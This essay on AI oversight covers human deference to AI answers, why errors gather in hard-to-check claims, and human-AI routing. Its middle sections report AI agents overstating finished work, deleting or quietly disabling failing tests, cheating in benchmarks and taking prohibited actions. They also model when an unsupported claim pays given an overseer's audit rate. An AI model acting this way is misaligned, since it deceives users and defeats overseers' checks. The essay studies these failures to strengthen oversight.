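In the transcripts from *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This is some evidence that cross-examination did not produce the gain, since if it had, longer conversations might have led to more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered on their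 own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

The transcripts don't prove this, since people probably also talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, where participants had five minutes to answer a question about a long story. The model's help raised their scores from 49% to 77%, and they couldn't have known the answers in advance. Some asked the model for quotations and looked for them in the story, so checking may account for part of the gain.

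Still, answer-or-defer could produce results like those on MMLU without anyone evaluating the model's answers. In a made-up example with scores close to the real ones, a person faces 100 questions with four options each. Working alone, they know 40 of the answers and guess the other 60, so they get about 55 right. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, they get 40 + 36 = 76 right.

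Now replace the model with a stronger one that knows everything the person knows and also gets 45 of the other 60 right.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 | 55 |
| Model alone | 60 | 85 |
| Person who answers or defers | 76 | 85 |
| Model's errors | 40 | 15 |
| Errors the person corrects | 16 | 0 |

The combined score goes up even though the person now contributes nothing, so anyone who looked only at that score would think oversight was improving. Even with the weaker model, the person corrected none of the 24 errors on questions they couldn't answer.

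Answer-or-defer remains useful as long as people have information the model lacks. For example, an official may have heard that the main hospital changed how it records asthma, which might not appear in any text available to the AI. But overseers using this strategy can't catch errors in claims outside their knowledge, which are usually the hardest for them to check.

### When research increases confidence in wrong answers

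Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model chose the right one 75% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the first experiment in detail in a longer version of the paper, also called *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people to answer four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants couldn't look anything up elsewhere. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answer every time.

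Each participant had one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, which is worse than chance. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions won't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

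Half of the participants could also read AI-written arguments for both answers before they started chatting. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement between the groups wasn't significant.

The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. A group of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each, in which they weren't allowed to use AI tools. They saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they rated how likely each option was to be correct before seeing the AI's answer, again after reading it, and again after the research.

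Each participant was expected to do about 16 hours of research in total. Participants answered about 74% of the questions correctly, but would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose when they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The overall increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants had some ability to tell them apart. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among a second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer on most of the questions.

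Participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One reported finding no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another couldn't follow a legal question well enough to reach a conclusion and sided with the AI because it was usually right.

A search that finds no evidence against an answer, like a passed software test, is reassuring only if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Suppose 25 of 100 AI answers are wrong, and research exposes 40% of the errors without casting doubt on any right answer. The research will expose 10 wrong answers, and confidence in each of the other 90 should rise from 75% to 83%, even though 15 of them are wrong.

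A person can therefore reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer. But because the research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong answers, average confidence across all 25 should fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The AI may have made its mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading. Participants may also have trusted the AI less than its record justified at first and more as they went on.

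A large group that researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers would help distinguish between these explanations. Only ten people in the study did this, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

Half of the 106 participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research on each answer. The questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Subject experts thought only 39% of the questions written for the AI's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Like the programmers who ran generic tests on code with silent defects, these participants could work hard on a check that was unlikely to expose the error.

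### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, participants had to give an answer or a probability. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still withhold judgment when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

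In the first two experiments, participants could request the model's advice on each question. In the first, 36% of responses were "I don't know" or blank without AI, compared with 6% with it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy was rewarded. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The percentages in the table are shares of all questions, including those participants declined to answer.

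| How the advice appeared | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders about pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders about pay | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with reminders about pay | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
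| Automatically, with reminders about pay | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only the first of these three experiments measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When participants were not paid for accuracy, their confidence averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it. The drop in "I don't know" responses explains little of this difference. Even if everyone who declined to answer without AI had reported zero confidence, confidence in the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

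When paid for accuracy, participants with access to AI requested its advice less often and answered more questions correctly. In the two experiments with reminders, they also said "I don't know" about six percentage points more often, but the gap between people with and without AI remained around 30 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on withholding, but found no evidence that it did.

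The cost of answering is clearest in the paid group that could request advice and saw reminders. Participants in this group got 76% of the questions wrong with AI and 32% without it. Under the payment rule, which deducted nothing for saying "I don't know", that is an average loss of 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

About three quarters of the additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know". The rest replaced right answers, so some people seem to have dropped an answer they would have got right, which someone following answer-or-defer wouldn't do. But some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the researchers accepted, for example, green, brown or blue for the turtle.

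### When deferring is sensible

Whether it makes sense to rely on advice depends on what a person could know beforehand. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Three leading chatbots often answered the same questions correctly, except for one about a character's car, so someone used to such chatbots could reasonably have expected good advice.

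Participants who faced no penalty for wrong answers had little reason to say "I don't know", so the results from paid participants are better evidence of a mistake. Those results show that people had trouble noticing when the AI was unreliable, but not how often people fail to withhold judgment in ordinary use, where AI advice is usually much better. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

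Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant that was randomly right or wrong about each puzzle. In their first experiment, people with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Overall confidence was 77% among people with access to the assistant and 65% among those without it.

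People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the assistant's overall accuracy, access would improve their results as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. People can therefore accept most of an AI's errors and still be better off with it. Participants could have checked the assistant's answers by working out the puzzles themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about checks people skip than about checks they cannot do.

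In another of the experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of the right advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Feedback would also be difficult to give on most hard claims, since someone would have to know the answer.

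Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. The system should be more reliable than the person's own judgment, but when withholding is also an option, it must also be reliable enough to justify the risk of a wrong answer. In the paid film quiz, answering was worthwhile if the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. For the official, who could gain 200 or lose 1,000, the chance has to be above 83%. An AI that is right 75% of the time is therefore good enough for the quiz but not for the official, even if the official has no better source.

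A user who can't check a claim but wants the right answer may do well to defer to a strong model. A rater who does the same gives the developer no new information, so it would be more useful for the rater to answer "I can't tell."

### How acceptance relates to checking

These experiments provide evidence that people often accept an AI system's answer when a check is missing or inconclusive. None of them shows that people check hard claims less than easy ones. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone in their second experiment to do the research, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants verified the AI's advice elsewhere.

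Spending more time on hard claims therefore won't necessarily prevent errors. An official could spend a week on the claim that "no other explanation fits the data" and find a dozen sound studies linking diesel exhaust to asthma. The studies would be consistent with the AI's explanation but wouldn't rule out a mild winter as an alternative.

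## Why errors can collect where nobody checks

Even if the AI system that wrote the asthma report took equal care over all 40 claims, the official would probably catch a wrong citation and miss a wrong causal judgement. The remaining errors would therefore still be more common among the claims that are hard to check. A system that responds to approval could make this worse, because it would have little reason to take care over claims where mistakes barely reduce approval.

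### When an unsupported claim pays

An unsupported claim is one that the AI states more confidently than its evidence allows. Let *g* be the extra approval this earns compared with an honest version, such as "the data don't settle this". The overseer examines claims of this kind in depth with probability *r*, the audit rate, and an examination exposes the problem with detection probability *d*. Exposure costs the AI a penalty *k*, which includes the approval it loses. On average, the claim therefore costs *r* × *d* × *k*, and it pays if

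*g* > *r* × *d* × *k*

Here is a made-up example with *g* = 1 and *k* = 10.

| | Cheap claim | Hard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Detection probability (*d*) | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Expected cost (*r* × *d* × *k*) | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Gain in approval (*g*) | 1 | 1 |
| Does the claim pay? | No | Yes |

An AI that followed these incentives would get its citations right and bluff about causes. To remove the incentive to bluff, the overseer has to audit hard claims at a rate of at least *g*/(*dk*), which is 1/(0.4 × 10), or 0.25. A rate of about 0.11 would be enough for citations, so this overseer checks them over seven times as often as deterrence requires. The extra checks may still be worthwhile, since they are easy and also catch honest mistakes.

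A larger penalty can replace some of the auditing. With the audit rate for hard claims left at 0.1, a penalty of 25 would remove the incentive. But a harsh penalty also falls on honest mistakes and could make the AI unwilling to state hard claims that are true. If checks are weak enough, auditing alone can't work. At a detection probability of 0.05, even an overseer who examined every claim would need a penalty of at least 20.

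The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much the same way in 1968, treating offenders as people who weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment. An AI system may not weigh anything like this, but errors can still collect in its claims that are hard to check.

### Survival, reinforcement and anticipation

The simplest reason errors collect in hard-to-check claims is that the overseer catches fewer of them there. If the AI makes 10 errors in 100 easy-to-check claims and 10 in 100 hard-to-check claims, then at the rates in the table the overseer catches an average of 7.6 errors in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Of the 12 errors that remain, 80% are in the hard-to-check claims, although the AI was equally reliable on both.

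Reinforcement learning from human ratings leaves more of an AI's errors in the areas where raters miss them. If raters reject wrong citations but approve wrong causal judgements, training will correct the citations but leave the causal judgements wrong, or make the model state them more confidently. This happens even if the model has no information about whether its outputs are checked.

Anticipation does require the AI to recognise or guess which claims someone is likely to examine. It then takes less care over the others. The deterrence condition applies most directly here because the AI is responding to the audit rate itself.

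An overseer could try to tell these explanations apart by announcing more audits of hard claims. If the AI anticipates checks, it should immediately make fewer errors in those claims. If training has reinforced the errors, they should decline only after the developer retrains the model with the new audits. If the errors remain only because nobody catches them, the AI will make as many as before and the overseer will catch more of them.

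Errors can survive simply because checking is uneven, and there is good evidence that it is. Community Notes volunteers rate fewer notes on hard claims, and programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed silent defects. Showing that errors also collect by the other two routes requires evidence about how AI systems respond to oversight. People have faced similar incentives for much longer than AI systems have.

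### How people respond when someone checks only part of their work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by taking effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

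This assumes that the worker is willing to put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus, and that the tasks compete for the same effort. If practice at one task improves the other, rewarding the measured task can help both.

The same logic applies to training on approval. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct citations and correct causal judgements, but also 10% of wrong citations and 80% of wrong causal judgements. Raising accuracy by 10 percentage points then raises approval by 8 points for citations but only 1 point for causal judgements, so training rewards accuracy eight times as strongly where checking is easy. Whether accuracy on hard-to-check claims then falls, stays the same or improves a little depends partly on how much the two skills have in common.

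Tax returns provide data on what happens when there is no independent information to check a report against. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, estimated in *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2022) how much income people misreported in tax years 2014 to 2016.

| What the agency hears from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
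| The payer reports nearly all of it | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Others report some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' income, rents | 55% |

Working largely from older audit data, the agency later projected that the tax people owed for 2022 exceeded what they paid on time by $696 billion.

Some of the 55% will be honest error, because a sole trader's accounts are harder to get right than a payslip. A Danish experiment suggests that expected checks matter too. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes how randomly chosen taxpayers were sent letters threatening an audit. The letters increased the income that people declared themselves but had no effect on income that employers or banks had already reported. Those taxpayers were anticipating checks, in the sense used above.

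Politicians also seem to respond to the threat of being checked. Before the 2012 US elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that legislators who got the letters were less likely to receive a negative rating or have their accuracy publicly questioned. Both outcomes were rare in both groups, so the estimate rests on few cases.

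An Italian experiment is closer to the worry about AI. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2022) worked with a fact-checking organisation and randomly chose which politicians' false statements it would correct. Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a correction, but also fewer statements that anyone could verify. An overseer who counted only the false statements would have judged the corrections a clear success. The vaguer statements may still have been an improvement, since a vague claim can mislead less than a precise falsehood, but part of the change was that the politicians had become harder to check.

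All of these people understood that someone might check them. Their behaviour shows that the incentive is real, but AI systems may respond differently.

### Training on approval

The best-known experiment on reinforcement used models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program.

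The programming reward shows how training can leave out the hard checks. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote only two or three simple ones. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. This reward matched the evaluators' later verdicts better than true correctness did.

They tried two rewards for the question task, one based on general preferences between chatbot responses and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question.

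| | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Error-catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 53% → 30% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 59% → 35% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 70% → 52% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The error-catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and they count "not sure" as catching the error. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions each time, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so less effort doesn't explain the drop in these rates.

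Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs than before training, but the increase was much smaller than with approval-based rewards. Many of them said they were unsure about the answers to the questions, because nothing had trained the model to make its arguments convincing. This comparison is the strongest part of the case for reinforcement, because it suggests that the flawed reward was mostly responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

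### A partial replication

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that faults in the setup may have caused much of the effect. In the question task, the reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified about 87% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

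They reran the version with the general reward. The original setup gave a similar result, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall.

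Wen and colleagues replied, in an earlier version of the critique, that the limited information was deliberate. They said a reward model without the passage imitates raters who have only a few minutes and can't read a long article to verify every answer. They also said that developers with less computing power commonly shorten text.

Both sides have a point, and their disagreement helps clarify when reinforcement is dangerous. Training improved accuracy when the reward contained information about which answers were right, but couldn't when it contained almost none. The multitask argument predicts this, since every answer is hard to check for a reward model without the passage. The critique does weaken the idea that ordinary RLHF reliably has this effect when the reward model can look up the answers.

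Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have caught fewer of the remaining errors from their more accurate model. They didn't rerun the programming task either, although they found that its problem descriptions were cut short about a third of the time. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on that task. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

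### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a pattern that looks like reinforcement in much larger models. When he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, they often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on larger or harder tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. In one case, a script to set up some computers failed, and the model that ran it reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked about it later, the model could identify the failure.

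Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete, including work that skipped the trickier parts. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent plan of sabotage, and they usually admitted omissions when he asked directly. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well.

This is one researcher's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt acknowledges that his use is unusual, with agents running for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they can do. Such tasks are harder to do and to check, so even an honest model would make more mistakes on them. But honest mistakes don't easily explain why the reports tended to overstate the work, since a model that was only making honest mistakes should sometimes understate it. Greenblatt almost never saw a model report unprompted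 that it might have done a bad job.

He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year for the kind of work he was doing. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If he is right, developers will first fix the overselling they can see.

An AI company employee who replied to the essay mostly agreed with its description, and now thought such behaviour was more common than they had believed. But they argued that it should be seen alongside the worse behaviour people had expected from models this capable, such as strategic attempts to subvert training, which hadn't appeared.

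Measurements of the problem vary widely. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that about 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The rate is much lower than Greenblatt's account might suggest, but he also expected less trouble in ordinary coding.

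Users' complaints are weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. People report the problems they notice, so a collection like this will contain few of the errors that users tend to miss, which matter most here.

### Differences between models

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of how often agents cheat. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table adds figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's report on the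 tracker (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary too widely for cheating to be an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so something about how a developer builds a particular model makes a large difference.

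A low score suggests that a model rarely cheats in ways Gray Swan can recognise. Developers can usually recognise that cheating too, and train against it. The tracker doesn't compare easy-to-check work with hard-to-check work, so it can't show whether the best models have stopped cutting corners altogether or mostly just where someone could tell. An overseer should probably trust GPT-6.2 Astra more than Gemini 3.8 Flash with an unattended task, but neither score helps much in judging a claim like "no other explanation fits the data".

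### Do models anticipate checks?

Some agents respond to what they are told about acceptance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to copy.

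Vaid also tested the effect of changing only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted". Most still copied one labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated when the rejection came from an AI reviewer. Agents copied accepted cheats more often, but rejection was a weak deterrent. In the deterrence condition, *k* is small for a cheat that loses only its own approval.

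Imitation seems to explain much of this behaviour. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to see, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The first group may have learned that cheating was normal, without estimating how often anyone audited submissions.

Zhang found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of real sessions. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then quietly disabled it. This suggests they had some idea of what a reviewer would object to, but it doesn't suggest they had picked the places where a reviewer was least likely to look.

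The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability provide more evidence of deliberate shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took prohibited actions without being prompted to cheat, and that when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning and actions may have missed some cases. Any missed cases would be errors that survived a check, so the measurements have the same weakness as the oversight they are meant to test.

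Researchers disagree about whether today's models go further and reason about how their training will score them. The company employee who replied to Greenblatt thought current models don't do this in any general way. Greenblatt was less sure. He thought Anthropic's models probably didn't, but that some of OpenAI's, perhaps only older ones, had reasoned about the grader fairly consistently.

Survival therefore has the best evidence, and it will occur wherever checking is uneven. The evidence for reinforcement includes one experiment with human evaluators, but the question-answering half of that experiment now looks fragile. Observations from larger models are consistent with reinforcement but have other explanations. The evidence for anticipation shows agents reacting to a stated rule or a visible verdict. None of these studies shows a model working out for itself which claims will go unchecked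 and letting its errors collect there. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same hard task, announcing different audit rates and comparing how often they make unsupported claims.

### Is checking easier than doing the work?

Errors have more room to collect when more claims stay hard to check despite efforts to make checking easier. Alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued about this online in 2022. Many plans for overseeing AI assume that people can recognise good work even if they couldn't have produced it.

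Wentworth's counterexample comes from computer science. Anyone can write a program that obviously stops, or one that obviously runs forever. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The programmer can choose an easy case, while the checker has to handle any program. Wentworth thought this would matter most when the programmer has a reason to find cases that the checker gets wrong.

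Christiano answered that the checker can be choosy too, and can send back a program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a clearer one. In everyday life, people find it easier to review a paper than to write it, and investigators catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit.

Wentworth replied that reviewers have an easier job only because nobody expects them to catch everything. He also thought that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people tend to outsource the kinds of work they can easily check. Christiano granted that proving a piece of software secure is much harder than writing secure software, but thought that overseers could manage without such a proof. Confirming a flaw is usually easy once it has been pointed out, even if finding it takes great skill, and other AI systems could point out flaws to overseers. He asked for examples of real flaws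 that remain hard to confirm after someone has pointed them out.

Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about what it would prove if nobody had seen a flaw that stays hard to confirm after someone points it out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He gave juries as a possible case, since they reach unreliable verdicts even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's argument. Christiano responded that researchers can look for a gradual trend, with flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by breaking in.

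Sending back unclear work is a form of withholding, and how well it works depends on what the AI can offer instead. The official can refuse to accept "no other explanation fits the data" and ask for evidence that is easier to check, such as a comparison with a similar city that kept its diesel buses. If the AI can provide that comparison, Christiano's strategy works well. If no such city exists, the official has avoided a possible error but still doesn't know why admissions fell. A tester can show that software is insecure by breaking into it, but the official has no similarly quick way to show that a causal claim is false.

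The two researchers were also partly discussing different goals. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching a problem was enough to delegate work. The deterrence condition supports this for an AI that responds to penalties. With *g* = 1 and *k* = 10, the overseer needs to catch only one unsupported claim in ten. But penalties don't prevent honest mistakes. An overseer who catches one honest mistake in ten leaves the other nine in place, and if any one of those could do serious damage, Wentworth is right to demand checks that catch nearly everything.

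## AI assistance and routing for human checkers

Christiano expected other AI systems to help overseers find flaws. An AI judge can help by assisting the person who decides or by making some of the decisions itself.

An AI assistant examines an output before the human checker does. For a claim in the asthma report, it might search for evidence, pick out relevant passages, reason about them and reach a verdict. The official then sees some or all of this work and decides whether to accept the claim. The official can copy a verdict, but has to judge the claim themselves if they see only the passages.

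Routing divides the decisions between the person and the AI. The AI judge gives each claim a verdict and a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the verdict stands without human review; otherwise, a person decides. Designers usually choose the threshold by testing several on claims whose correct answers they already know. In another version, a person also judges every claim, and the system uses whichever verdict comes with more confidence. This version may be more accurate, but it saves no human time.

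Designers can also combine assistance with routing, so that people check the low-confidence claims with an assistant's help. People then use the assistant on the claims where it is least reliable.

### The most that routing can gain

Routing can improve on the better of the two judges only if the person and the AI make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures this by sorting items according to who judges them correctly. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with groups of three people, taking each group's most common answer as its judgment.

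| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items that humans get right and the AI gets wrong, here 12.7%. The risk, *R*, is the share that humans get wrong and the AI gets right, here 15.5%. The AI alone scored 65.3% and the humans alone 62.5%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the humans or the AI has it, would score 78.0%. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is always the smaller of Ω and *R*. A real router beats the AI alone only if, among the items it gives to humans, there are more that only the humans get right than that only the AI gets right.

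If human and AI errors were unrelated, humans would have been right on 62.5% of the items the AI got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. The actual opportunity was much smaller because items that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

Even this ceiling overstates what routing could gain. On true-or-false questions, someone who flips a coin will be right on about half of the questions the AI gets wrong. The ceiling counts those lucky guesses as possible gains, but no router could identify them in advance.

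### A success in fact-checking

The best results come from *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which Google DeepMind researchers tested both designs on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

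The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the human one on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On these, humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These sentences were about 15% of the total, so the humans' 11-point advantage on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly overstates it, but the combination was also more accurate than the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

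They also tested what an assistant should show raters. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each saw either none of the AI's work or different parts of it. The table gives some results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
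| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than with nothing |

Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only form of assistance that significantly raised their overall accuracy on these sentences. The evidence helped where the AI was right and did not lower accuracy where the AI was wrong, possibly because the AI had sometimes found a useful page and misread it. Reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, but they also led raters to accept more of its errors. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and raters may have ignored them.

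For the asthma report, this suggests the assistant should show the official temperature records for the two winters and any notes on how hospitals code asthma, but not its own view on whether another explanation fits.

Routing the low-confidence sentences to raters who saw evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than routing them to unassisted raters in an earlier round. Some of that gain may come from practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool had improved so much that routing reached 90.3% without assistance. Evidence no longer helped them, and the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer therefore can't test an assistant once and assume it will keep helping the same people.

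### Hard for the AI, harder for people

Routing improved accuracy much less in a study with a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) tested it on 952 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9% alone, and humans scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. That is about four questions, far too few to distinguish from chance.

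Humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could have gained little over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was also little help in finding those items. On 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted humans only 28.4%. Questions that the AI was unsure about were usually hard for people too. Routing worked in the DeepMind experiment because people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

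Xu and colleagues' first assistant showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted the AI's answer when it was right. The gain was 17 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong.

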